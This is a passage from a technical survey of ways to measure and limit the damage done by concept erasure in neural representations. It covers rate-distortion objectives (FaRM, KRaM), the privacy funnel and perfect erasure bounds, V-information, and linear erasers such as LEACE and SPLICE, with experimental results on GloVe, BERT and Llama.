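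If Y is the next token, the bottleneck's distortion resembles the KL divergence between a model's outputs before and after an edit. But the bottleneck uses the best possible prediction from X̂, which an ideal refitted reader would make, while the edited model uses the prediction of its frozen layers. If we treat the original model's predictions as the true distribution of Y, the edited model's average KL divergence is the sum of two parts. The first is the bottleneck's distortion, which comes from missing information. The second is the KL divergence between the best prediction from X̂ and the frozen layers' prediction, which comes from the frozen layers using the remaining information poorly.

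**A task's own loss** can also serve as the distortion. Harell, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Distortion Theory in Coding for Machines and its Applications*, study images that only a machine will analyse. A camera runs the first half of a network and sends compressed features to a server, which runs the second half. The paper measures distortion at the server's output, so the second half is a frozen reader. *Rate-Distortion in Image Coding for Machines* (2022) notes that two earlier compression models were trained on the squared error of the features instead, the same shortcut as using activation distance.

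*Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) defines distortion as the largest increase in loss on any task in a chosen set, assuming an ideal predictor fitted to the compressed data. If the order of 1,000 coin flips is irrelevant to every task in the set, it is enough to store the number of heads, which takes about 6 bits instead of 1,000. For image classification on the ImageNet dataset, the paper's compressor used less than a thousandth of the bits of JPEG without lowering accuracy. Almost all the detail that makes a copy look faithful was irrelevant to those tasks, but it could matter for others.

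| Distortion measure | What someone has to choose | Cost of flipping every sign, for data centred on zero |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | A norm | Four times the cost of deleting everything |
| Log loss on the representation | Nothing beyond the data | None |
| Information bottleneck | The relevant variable Y | None |
| Loss of a frozen reader | The task and the reader | Possibly a wrong answer on every input |
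| Worst case over refitted readers | A set of tasks | None |

### The coding rate as a volume

Computing R(D) for real representations is rarely possible, because it requires their full distribution. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations via the Principle of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, use a formula that needs only a sample:

R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/ε²)Σ).

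Here d is the number of coordinates, ε² is the squared error allowed per vector, and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the sample, which equals the covariance matrix if the data have mean zero. The determinant is a product over the principal axes, so an axis with variance λ contributes ½ log₂(1 + dλ/ε²) bits.

Geometrically, R is roughly the logarithm of the number of small balls, each with a radius equal to the allowed error, that it takes to fill the region the representations occupy. Naming the ball that contains a vector describes the vector accurately enough. With two axes of variance 15 and 3 and an allowed error of 2, the axes contribute 2 bits and 1 bit, so the rate is 3 bits. Removing the variance along the smaller axis lowers the rate to 2 bits.

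The formula makes two approximations. First, it only approximates the rate of a Gaussian, which is about 2.7 bits for these variances. *Pursuit of a Discriminative Representation for Multiple Subspaces via Sequential Games* (2022) describes it as a regularised version of the exact function. When the allowed error is large, the exact calculation gives no bits to the axes with the least variance. Second, the formula assumes the data are Gaussian. As the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, a Gaussian has the highest rate for a given variance, so the formula can greatly overstate the rate of other data. In the example with coordinates of ±10 and ±1, two bits identify every vector exactly, but with an allowed error of 0.02 the formula gives almost 10 bits.

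Yu and colleagues maximise the coding rate of the whole dataset minus the average rate within each class, so that each class becomes compact and the classes point in different directions. This makes the classes easier to tell apart, whereas concept erasure needs to make them harder to tell apart.

### FaRM

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced fairness-aware rate maximisation, or FaRM. It trains a neural network to transform the representations, in repeated rounds of four steps:

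1. The network maps each representation to a new vector.
2. Layer normalisation gives all new vectors the same length, since otherwise the network could raise the rate just by making them longer.
3. The algorithm computes R, the coding rate of all new vectors, and R_c, the average rate within each class of the concept, weighted by class size.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network to increase R_c + R.

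Increasing R_c makes vectors with the same label less alike, so the label reveals little about where a vector lies. Increasing R spreads out the whole set, which is meant to preserve other information.

This objective never compares a new vector with the original. If the network swapped the new vectors of two words with the same label, R and R_c would not change. Whether other information survives must therefore depend on the shape of the network and how long it trains. Consistent with this, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report that when they erased gender from biographies, a shallower network or shorter training kept profession readable but also left a lot of gender information.

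A second version of FaRM protects a chosen task. It trains a classifier along with the network and maximises λ(R_c − R) minus the classifier's cross-entropy, with λ set to 0.01. This version subtracts the overall rate R, which pulls the classes into the same space, and the task loss stops the vectors from collapsing. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi maximised R_c − R on word embeddings without a task, a probe's accuracy on gender fell to 49.8%, but the vectors had collapsed from 300 dimensions to 2.

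### KRaM

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, extended the idea to concepts that aren't categories, such as a percentage or a list of scores. Their method, the kernelised rate-distortion maximiser (KRaM), starts from a table G of dot products between every pair of the n new vectors. It multiplies each entry by the matching entry of a second table K, the kernel, which records how similar the two concept labels are:

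R_K = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) G∘K),

where ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If every entry of K is 1, R_K equals the ordinary coding rate. For a categorical concept, K is 1 for pairs with the same label and 0 for all others, so only dot products within a class count. For a continuous concept, K falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the labels grow further apart. Maximising R_K makes vectors with similar labels less alike.

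KRaM also penalises changes in the total volume. It maximises R_K − λ|R − b|, where b is the coding rate of the original representations. Without the second term, the vectors can spread into new directions while the classes remain separable. Minimising R instead would compress the vectors together, as in FaRM's collapse to two dimensions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first tried to enforce R = b exactly, but this interfered with erasure.

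Neither objective guarantees erasure. Suppose one class consists of the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other of (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Both classes and the whole set are spread equally over the two axes, so R, R_c and R_K are all as high as they can be for vectors of length 1. If these were the original representations, neither method could improve its score by moving them, yet a straight line separates the classes. The objectives miss this difference because they use only averages of products of coordinates, which are the same for a vector and its opposite. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also says that these methods guarantee neither perfect erasure nor the most useful result, and turns to bounds from a related problem, the privacy funnel.

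Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measure how much of the original survives by finding each vector's k nearest neighbours before and after the edit and averaging the share that overlaps. They set k to half the dataset, so random vectors score 0.5, not 0. When they deleted directions one by one from synthetic data, the score correlated at 0.99 with a classifier's accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because both numbers fall as more directions are deleted. Three cruder measures, based on how often each vector appears among other vectors' neighbours, also reached 0.87 to 0.91.

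### What the experiments found

Both papers erased gender from GloVe, a set of word embeddings with one fixed vector per word. They trained on the 7,500 most male-associated, female-associated and neutral words, and tested erasure with a nonlinear probe.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy (%) | Neighbour overlap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 1.00 | 300 |
| RLACE | 95.5 | 0.93 | 300 |
| INLP | 86.3 | 0.85 | 210 |
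| KRaM with a linear map | 67.0 | 0.73 | 130 |
| FaRM | 53.9 | 0.65 | 247 |
| KRaM | 52.6 | 0.65 | 246 |
| Random vectors | 50.2 | 0.50 | 300 |

FaRM and KRaM removed nearly all the gender information the probe could find, but doing so reduced their neighbour overlap to only 30% of the way from the level of random vectors to that of the originals. The linear methods left much of the gender information. The rank of a set of vectors, the number of independent directions they span, doesn't show how much information they retain, because random vectors have full rank and retain none of the original information. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi had cited FaRM's rank as evidence that it retains more information than INLP.

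For texts, the researchers could also test a control concept. The next table gives FaRM's results on tweets, where the author's dialect stands in for race, and on BERT's representations of biographies. In the skewed tweets, 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad tweets came from the other.

| Property and data | No edit (%) | INLP (%) | FaRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (erased), balanced tweets | 87.7 | 69.5 | 54.2 |
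| Sentiment, balanced tweets | 75.5 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| Race (erased), skewed tweets | 87.4 | 69.9 | 52.1 |
| Sentiment, skewed tweets | 71.9 | 64.5 | 63.5 |
| Gender (erased), biographies | 99.6 | 94.9 | 55.6 |
| Profession, biographies | 80.9 | 77.8 | 55.8 |

On balanced tweets, FaRM made race almost impossible to recover and lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point. On skewed tweets, sentiment accuracy fell by more than eight points, though much of that loss may be legitimate because race and sentiment are correlated there. KRaM, tested on the balanced tweets, erased race about as well (54.0%) but lowered sentiment accuracy more, to 72.4%.

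The results on the biographies are harder to interpret. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi attribute the 25-point loss to the link between gender and profession. INLP lost only 3 points, but it left gender almost fully readable, so its result doesn't show how much of FaRM's loss was avoidable. The version of FaRM that protects a task kept profession almost perfectly predictable, with an F1 score of 99.9. But it had the advantage of training BERT itself on profession labels, and a probe for gender still scored 7.4 points above the majority baseline.

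KRaM's results on non-categorical concepts were also mixed. In data on 1,994 US communities, erasing the share of African-American residents raised a probe's mean squared error on that share from 0.030 to 0.104, and the error in predicting the crime rate from 0.046 to 0.069. Random vectors gave errors of 0.251 and 0.211. When KRaM removed scores for six categories of religion from GPT-3.5 embeddings of online comments, accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%.

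The coding rate is a stand-in for information. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tried using mutual information itself, maximising it with the original vectors and minimising it with the concept. They tested four neural estimators of mutual information on GloVe. The one that erased gender best brought accuracy down to 50.2%, but its vectors had a neighbour overlap of 0.53, and their similarities had a correlation of only 0.10 with human ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.65 and 0.48 for KRaM. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training the estimators and the eraser together. Another possible reason is that mutual information ignores distance, so vectors can keep a lot of information even after their neighbours have changed. With one of the other estimators, gender could still be predicted with 98.1% accuracy at an overlap of 0.55.

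### Volume without structure

A random rotation of all the activations leaves the coding rate unchanged, because the variances along the principal axes stay the same. It also preserves every vector's neighbours. A refitted linear reader can undo the rotation, but the frozen layers of a language model would receive unusable inputs. LEACE, the smallest edit that linearly erases a concept, always lowers the coding rate of centred representations because it removes the variance along at least one direction. Ranking edits by coding rate would therefore put a random rotation ahead of LEACE.

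KRaM's volume penalty has the same weakness. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues increased its weight λ, gender became easier to recover and the neighbour overlap didn't improve. The overlap fell slightly at high values of λ, and they think this may be because the network matches the total rate without preserving the structure of the representations.

FaRM's results on word embeddings suggest how much a fixed reader can lose. The standard way to compare two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a formula that stays the same after an edit. On three sets of human similarity ratings, FaRM lowered the correlation between cosines and ratings by 28% to 35%, in one case from 0.695 to 0.503. Losses were smaller on tasks where a classifier can adapt to the new vectors. The F1 score for part-of-speech tagging fell from 95.2% to 93.0%, and accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews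 fell from 80.9% to 74.6%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi acknowledge that FaRM doesn't preserve distances, but argue that the vectors remain useful for later tasks. That defence is reasonable for someone who will train a new classifier, but neither paper fed the edited vectors back into the later layers of the model that produced them.

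## How much information perfect erasure must remove

FaRM and KRaM maximise a volume to try to preserve information. Mutual information directly measures how much survives, and we can use it to calculate how much even the best possible eraser would have to destroy.

Let A be the concept, X the original representation and Z = f(X) the edited one. The eraser should maximize the utility I(Z;X), the number of bits that Z reveals about X, while keeping the leakage I(Z;A), the number of bits that Z reveals about A, at or near zero. It takes only X as input, not the concept label, so it can process new, unlabelled inputs.

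### The privacy funnel

The problem comes from research on data privacy. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) considers a user who wants to share some data with an analyst but keep a correlated fact private. For example, someone might share film ratings to get recommendations but want to hide a political preference (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017, *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*). The user releases an altered version of the data, and the analyst uses it to update a belief about the private fact. The threat is how much that belief improves on average, which equals I(Z;A) if the belief is scored by log loss.

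Makhdoumi and colleagues used log loss for utility as well, which turns a limit on distortion into a minimum for I(Z;X). The resulting problem, called the **privacy funnel**, is to find the map from X to Z, possibly a random one, that has the least leakage while keeping utility at or above u. It reverses the goals of the information bottleneck.

Limiting the leakage also limits how much an analyst can gain under other scores. If the loss from a wrong belief never exceeds L in absolute value, the analyst gains at most 2√2 · L · √I(Z;A), where I(Z;A) is the leakage in nats. This guarantee is weak when leakage is small but not zero. With L = 1, a leakage of 0.01 nats still allows a gain of up to 0.28.

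The algorithm of Makhdoumi and colleagues searches for the best map by starting with a separate output for every value of X and repeatedly merging the two outputs whose merger reduces leakage most, as long as utility stays above the target. The map it finds may be only locally optimal. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) proved in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can compute the optimum in every case, or even approximate it to within an error that shrinks with the square of the number of representations. Researchers therefore rely on bounds.

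### Bounds on what can survive

Z depends on the concept only through X, so Z reveals as much about X and A together as about X alone. We can split that total into what Z reveals about A and what it reveals about X to someone who already knows A:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A).

The last term can't exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known. If the leakage is zero, it follows that

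I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A).

If the utility is at least u, then by the same equation the leakage is at least u − H(X|A). Bruno and Vaccaro show that an eraser meets this bound if and only if Z and A together determine X.

An upper bound on the smallest achievable leakage comes from a crude eraser that releases X unchanged with probability u/H(X) and otherwise releases a blank. Its utility is u and its leakage is u · I(A;X)/H(X), so the best eraser leaks no more than that. If ε(u) is the smallest leakage possible at utility u, then

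max{0, u − H(X|A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A;X)/H(X).

Suppose there are eight equally likely representations, four of texts about women and four of texts about men. The representation X carries 3 bits, of which 1 is gender, so perfect erasure can keep at most 2. An eraser that keeps 2.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits of gender information, and the crude eraser would leak 0.83.

Calmon and colleagues show that either bound can be exact. If X consists of the concept A and an independent part W, releasing W alone keeps H(X|A) bits and leaks nothing about A. If X is a function of A, any information Z carries about X is also information about A, so perfect erasure leaves no information about X. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, which applied the funnel to concept erasure in 2025, gives the upper bound as the minimum leakage, but a good eraser can often leak less.

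Perfect erasure must remove at least H(X) − H(X|A) of information, which equals I(X;A) and can't exceed the entropy of the concept. So if an eraser can reach this minimum, it can erase a two-valued concept by removing at most one bit, however much else the representation contains.

### When the bound is out of reach

Suppose a representation X has two equally likely values, and each matches one gender 90% of the time. X reveals 0.53 bits about gender A, so H(X|A) is 0.47 bits. A perfect eraser that sees only X can't keep any of those 0.47 bits. It produces one distribution of outputs Z for each value of X, and the outputs for men and women mix these two distributions in proportions of 9:1 and 1:9. The mixtures can be equal only if the two distributions are equal, which means Z reveals nothing about X.

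In *Fundamental limits of perfect privacy*, Calmon, Makhdoumi Kakhaki and Medard (2015) showed that perfect erasure can leave some information about the data X if and only if the smallest principal inertia component is zero. These components are the squared correlations between functions of the concept A and functions of X, ranked from the strongest pair down. When the smallest is zero, some function of X varies but has the same average for every value of A. If that average is zero, the eraser can toss a coin whose chance of heads is ½ plus a small multiple of the function. Heads then come up half the time for every value of A, but each toss reveals a little about X. Such a function always exists when X has more possible values than A.

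The coin example shows that some information can survive perfect erasure, but not how much. To find the maximum, *On Perfect Privacy* (2017) first lists the corners of the set of distributions of X that an output may imply without revealing the concept, then solves a linear program. With two independent constraints, the list has at most six corners for four possible representations, and up to about 50 million for 10,000.

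These results apply to finite sets, and Calmon and colleagues warn that their result may fail for infinite sets. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* shows that it does fail for jointly Gaussian data, where perfect privacy is impossible if the map takes only the data as input but possible if it also takes the private variable.

Access to the label also helps in the two-valued example. A formula in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (Coban, Shkel and Telatar, 2026) implies that an eraser with access to gender could keep 0.2 of the 0.47 bits. More generally, the paper cites a result that an eraser with the label can always come within log₂(I(X;A) + 1) + 4 bits of H(X|A). For a two-valued concept, this gap is at most 5 bits.

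### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that X, Z and A each have finitely many values, and that X has more of them than A. Word embeddings fit this, since a vocabulary is finite. The paper also assumes that no representation occurs under two values of the concept (the concept groups have disjoint supports). X then determines the concept, so the unavoidable loss is the full entropy of A. *MUtE* (2026), which extends the approach to continuous representations, makes a similar assumption and defends it as a workable approximation on the grounds that probes often classify concepts almost perfectly.

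Under these assumptions, the bound is easy to reach when the groups have the same probabilities in a different order. The slides for *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* show three groups of four representations, each with the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in some order. The eraser maps the most likely representation of every group to one output, the second most likely to another, and so on. All groups then have the same distribution of outputs, so the output contains no information about the group. Anyone who knows the group can recover the original representation from the output, so nothing else is lost, and the eraser is a **perfect erasure function**. If the groups are equally common, 1.85 of the original 3.43 bits remain.

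The slides present the matching probabilities as necessary for reaching the bound. That is true of deterministic erasers, which always give the same output for the same input and can do very badly without the match. Suppose one group has three equally likely representations and the other has four. Each output's probability is then a multiple of 1/3 for the first group and of 1/4 for the second. Perfect erasure requires the two probabilities to be equal, which is possible only at 0 and 1, so a deterministic eraser has to send every representation to the same output.

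For unequal groups, the method therefore uses randomness. It chooses a common output distribution Q and links each group to Q with a **minimum entropy coupling**. A coupling is a joint distribution of two variables whose separate distributions are fixed. The one with the lowest entropy makes each variable as informative as possible about the other. For each input, the eraser draws an output at random from the values linked to it in its group's coupling. Every group's outputs follow Q, so the leakage is zero. Finding the exact coupling is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum entropy. To choose Q, the method tries each group's distribution and a candidate found by Bayesian optimisation, a search that tests a small number of promising options.

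*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* concludes that the bound cannot be met when the groups are unequal, and leaves open which Q is best. But Coban and colleagues note that the bound can be met exactly whenever the concept is a function of the data, which is always the case when the groups have disjoint supports. To see how, suppose group 1 has representations a and b, each with probability 0.5, and group 2 has c with probability 0.7 and d with probability 0.3. We can lay each group's representations end to end along a line of length 1 and cut the line wherever either group has a boundary.

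| Piece of the line | Length | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | a | c |
| 2 | 0.2 | b | c |
| 3 | 0.3 | b | d |

The eraser outputs the number of the piece that contains the input. If an input covers two pieces, the eraser picks one at random in proportion to length, so b becomes piece 2 with probability 0.4 and piece 3 with probability 0.6. Both groups produce the pieces with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the leakage is zero. Group and piece together identify the input, so if the groups are equally common, the eraser keeps all 0.94 bits of H(X|A). Using the better of the two groups' own distributions as Q keeps only 0.70 bits. The 2025 method's loss on unequal groups therefore comes from its choice of Q, not from a fundamental limit.

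### Synthetic data and text embeddings

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* tested erasure on synthetic three-dimensional points with a two-valued concept. The researchers drew a finite set of points for each group, gave the points uniform, Gaussian or unequal probabilities, and sampled 10,000 representations per group. They reported the results in plots, without exact figures. With matching probabilities, the perfect erasure function reached the bound with no leakage. With unequal probabilities, it still had no leakage but fell short of the bound, and Bayesian optimisation helped slightly.

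INLP, LEACE and a solver designed for the privacy funnel kept most of the information but leaked a lot about the concept. FaRM and KRaM leaked little about the concept but lost much of the other information. The comparison favours the new method because these data satisfy its assumptions exactly and the researchers knew the true probabilities.

They also erased gender from GloVe word embeddings and religion from online comments. They represented the comments as vectors of 3,072 numbers from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model, which they call GPT-4 representations. Religion had six values (Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and other), so by the bound, perfect erasure need not remove more than 2.6 bits. Here the true probabilities were unknown, and the researchers estimated them from the sample. Their method leaked less about the concept than all the others, with utility close to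 that of FaRM and KRaM. When a toxicity classifier was trained on the edited comments, its scores depended less on religion and its error rose only slightly. Bayesian optimisation did not help in 3,072 dimensions.

The researchers could not estimate the mutual information between the original and edited vectors because the vectors had too many dimensions. Instead, they trained a neural network to reconstruct the original vector from the edited one and reported its mean squared error, so the real-data results again depend on squared distance.

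### Unavoidable loss and waste

The equation behind the bounds also gives an exact account of what any eraser destroys:

H(X|Z) = [I(X;A) − I(Z;A)] + H(X|Z,A).

The left side is the total loss. The bracket is the information about the concept that the eraser removed, and the last term is waste, the information about the original that can't be recovered even from Z and the concept together. In the example with eight representations, an eraser that pairs each representation of a text about a woman with one about a man loses 1 bit, all of it about gender. An eraser that returns a constant loses 3 bits, 2 of which are waste. Elazar and colleagues' control, which restores the erased label and retrains the output layer, is an experimental version of this split.

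Activation distance has no equivalent. We can subtract LEACE's distance from that of another linear eraser, but the difference only measures how much farther the other eraser moves the activations, and that extra movement may not have destroyed any information.

Some waste is unavoidable. In the example where each of two representations matches one gender 90% of the time, an eraser without access to the label must waste 0.47 bits to erase gender perfectly. Other waste comes from training. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that training its encoder for too few rounds can limit what it preserves, while too much pretraining can make the concept harder to erase.

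*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports an experiment in which the other content of a representation depends more and more on the concept. Leakage stayed at chance, while the information kept about the other content fell smoothly. The theory predicts this pattern as the overlap grows, but a smooth decline doesn't show that the losses were as small as possible.

### What mutual information misses

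Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one map, so scrambling representations doesn't reduce it. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 equally likely representations. One eraser leaves the first group in place and maps the second one-to-one onto similar members of the first. Another maps each group one-to-one onto the same 10,000 points at random. Both are perfect erasure functions and keep 13.3 bits. But the second leaves only one member of the first group in place on average, and a frozen reader would produce nonsense for nearly all the others.

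*MUtE* treats this as a gap in the theory, since the conditions for perfect erasure do not determine the map. An eraser implies counterfactual maps, which turn a representation from one group into its counterpart in another, and *MUtE* adds a criterion based on these maps. Without such a criterion, pairing "king" with "actress" scores as well as pairing it with "queen".

Mutual information also gives every bit the same weight, whether it identifies a profession or a meaningless detail. The total loss limits the damage to any one task. If an eraser destroys one bit in total, an ideal refitted reader can't lose more than one bit about anything. But the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit, so even the eraser that keeps the most information may remove everything a task needs.

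A third difficulty is that counting values in a sample cannot measure information when every text has its own vector. In a file of 10,000 distinct vectors, any eraser that keeps them distinct appears to preserve all 13.3 bits, and the edited vectors still determine every text's concept label. By this count, LEACE would usually appear to remove no information, about the concept or anything else.

The definition does not work for continuous representations. If X has a continuous distribution and Z is an exact copy, Z carries infinitely many bits about X, because each decimal place adds 3.3 bits and the places never end. The same is true for any deterministic eraser whose output varies continuously. After LEACE deletes one of BERT's 768 dimensions, the other 767 still carry infinitely many bits about the original, so the score is the same as for no edit. H(X|A) is also infinite, so the bound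 no longer limits anything. Leakage remains finite because the concept has only a few values.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the total finite, but most of the bits can then be low-order digits that no reader needs. Another remedy is to add noise to Z. For Gaussian data, halving noise that is already small adds about one bit per dimension to the total, or 768 bits for BERT, whereas erasing gender need not remove more than one bit. The choice of noise therefore affects the score far more than the erasure does. Someone also has to decide how much noise counts as small, which again requires choosing a norm.

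### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is reading. It starts from a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates it, the **V-information** that Z carries about a target Y is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing Z, and H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest when the predictor sees Z. If V contains every possible function, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z) is the ordinary mutual information between Y and Z. If V is more limited, the difference can be smaller than the mutual information. For example, an encrypted message contains all the original information, but a reader without the key can't use it.

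When V-information is used to evaluate an eraser, Y can be the concept or anything that should survive erasure. If V contains only logistic regressions, zero V-information about the concept is equivalent to linear guardedness under cross-entropy. LEACE is therefore a perfect eraser against logistic regressions.

V-information fixes several of these weaknesses. Randomly shuffling representations usually destroys the V-information available to a linear predictor, so scrambling now counts as a loss. V-information is also finite for a concept or a categorical task, even when Z is continuous. Xu and colleagues prove that it can be estimated reliably from high-dimensional data, given suitable limits on V.

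*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* measured V-information in its synthetic experiments, using neural networks to predict either the concept or which original point an edited vector came from. A limited classifier can only underestimate mutual information. The utility estimate is therefore conservative, since at least that much information survived, but the leakage estimate may be too low because a stronger classifier might find more.

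Unlike mutual information, V-information can also increase through computation. In the earlier example with a cluster of points in each quadrant, a linear reader has no usable information about the concept if the clusters are symmetric and equally large. Once a layer multiplies the two coordinates, the reader has a full bit. BERT's later layers may do something similar when they make erased part-of-speech information readable again. A test at the edited layer with a weak V can therefore miss information that the rest of the network can extract.

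V-information uses the best predictor in V, chosen after the edit, so it describes a refitted reader with limited powers rather than a frozen one. For linear readers, flipping every sign still counts as harmless. If V contains only the frozen reader and constant guesses, V-information compares the frozen reader's log loss with that of the best constant.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a pointwise version that gives each input a value, which is negative if the predictor would have done better by ignoring that input. Comparing these values before and after an edit could show the inputs on which the edit hurt prediction most.

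We still have to choose the target, Y. Using the whole original representation avoids having to pick specific tasks, but V then needs a way to score predictions of thousands of continuous numbers. The simplest option, a Gaussian prediction with fixed variance, leads back to squared error and therefore to choosing a norm. A specific target such as profession doesn't require a norm, but the score then measures only how erasure affected information about profession.

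## Measuring damage by accuracy on chosen tasks

Many researchers choose a task that matters to them, such as recognising a person's profession, and report how much accuracy on it falls when they erase a concept such as gender. An erasure method can also use the task's labels to determine which information to preserve.

### Building a task into a linear eraser

Holstege and colleagues did this with SPLICE, short for simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation. As before, C is the matrix of covariances between the representation and the concept. Let D be the matching matrix for the task label. SPLICE is the matrix P that moves the representations least while satisfying two constraints:

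PC = 0 and PD = D.

LEACE also satisfies PC = 0, which guards the concept. The new constraint, PD = D, keeps the representation's covariance with the task exactly as it was. The solution is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW,

where W whitens the data, as in LEACE. The columns of U span the whitened directions at right angles to the concept's. The columns of V span the space onto which SPLICE projects, which contains the task's whitened directions and everything at right angles to both concept and task. If the concept's and the task's directions are already at right angles after whitening, SPLICE and LEACE are the same. If they share a direction, the constraints contradict each other and no solution exists.

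Suppose the whitened representations have two uncorrelated coordinates, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The concept covaries only with a, while the task's covariances with a and b are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. LEACE maps (a, b) to (0, b), which removes the task's covariance with the first coordinate. SPLICE maps (a, b) to (0.75b, b). The new first coordinate, 0.75b, has the same covariance with the task as a did, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and no covariance with the concept, because b has none.

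SPLICE makes a larger edit than LEACE to achieve this. In the example, the mean squared distance is 1 for LEACE and 1.56 for SPLICE. For a two-valued concept and a two-valued task, SPLICE's mean squared distance is always 1/(1 − ρ²) times LEACE's, where ρ is the correlation between the best linear predictions of the concept and the task. In the example, ρ is 0.6. If it were 0.9, the ratio would be 5.3.

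### Why distance is irrelevant to a refitted linear reader

SPLICE's output contains no information that LEACE's lacks, since both depend only on b. A linear reader retrained on either one can produce the same scores. Holstege and colleagues' refitting theorem extends this to any two projections with the same kernel. If one projection sends two points to the same place, the points differ only along the kernel, so the other projection also merges them. An invertible linear map therefore turns each output of one projection into the matching output of the other. The reader's weights can absorb this map, so the same predictions are possible in both cases. Retraining produces the same predictions if the loss has a single best solution and no penalty on large weights.

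For this kind of reader, activation distance does not predict task loss. A projection that sent (a, b) to (1000b, b) would move activations by a mean squared distance of about a million, but the refitted reader would do exactly as well as after LEACE.

Where an eraser moves the representations matters when the readout is penalized for large weights. To reproduce the score b, the readout needs weights whose squares sum to 1 after LEACE but only 0.64 after SPLICE, so the penalty interferes less with the task after SPLICE. In Holstege and colleagues' experiments, the differences between erasers disappeared as the penalty shrank.

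Where erasure moves the representations also affects a frozen reader's output, though its accuracy may not change. In the example, the best linear predictor of the task has weights proportional to 0.6 and 0.8. Frozen with exactly these weights, it outputs 0.8b after LEACE and 1.25b after SPLICE. The two scores always have the same sign, so a threshold at zero gives the same decisions. SPLICE only makes the predictions more confident. Their squared error is also higher than after LEACE, as the earlier result on frozen least-squares readers implies. Any advantage for SPLICE has to come from other situations, such as test data in which the concept and the task are no longer correlated. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLICE should beat LEACE.

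### Erasing gender while keeping profession

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors from short biographies, erased gender from its last layer, and retrained the classifier with a penalty. They varied how often gender matched the professor label in the training data, and tested on biographies where gender and label were unrelated. The more often gender matched the label in training, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE and SAL, both in overall accuracy and on the combination of gender and label with the lowest accuracy.

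Retained covariance is a poor measure of lost information because, like distance, it depends on where the points land. When gender matched the label in 90% of training biographies, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the representation's covariance with profession, and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLICE keeps 100%. By the refitting theorem, a linear reader retrained without a penalty would do equally well after all three, so the low figures for LEACE and SAL don't show that they destroyed almost everything about profession.

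The next table covers the full dataset, with 28 professions and their natural link to gender. The gap is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicts their profession.

| Eraser | Accuracy, frozen (%) | Average per profession, frozen (%) | Gap, frozen | Accuracy, retrained (%) | Average per profession, retrained (%) | Gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
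| None | 81.31 | 65.52 | 14.20 | 81.55 | 72.94 | 14.24 |
| SAL | 78.35 | 62.17 | 13.26 | 81.47 | 72.30 | 12.90 |
| LEACE | 81.07 | 65.09 | 12.12 | 81.62 | 72.74 | 13.13 |
| SPLICE | 81.11 | 65.22 | 12.36 | 81.64 | 73.08 | 13.27 |

With a frozen last layer, SAL lowered accuracy by 3 points and LEACE by about 0.2. Both delete the same direction, so the difference comes entirely from where they move the representations. This is direct evidence that a smaller edit can do less damage when the last layer is frozen. SPLICE makes a larger edit than LEACE, with no measurable benefit. After retraining, all three erasers did equally well.

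LEACE improved fairness modestly, narrowing the gap by about 2 points with a frozen last layer and 1 point after retraining. *LEACE* describes its guarantee as a form of statistical parity, but it only equalises average scores over the whole dataset. It doesn't require men and women in the same profession to get similar scores or to pass the threshold at equal rates.

### Keeping factual gender in Llama

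Some words are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and others only by stereotype, such as "plumber". Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual gender score. They erased the stereotype score from the last layer, while SPLICE protected the factual one. The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he", so a value of 1 means no effect.

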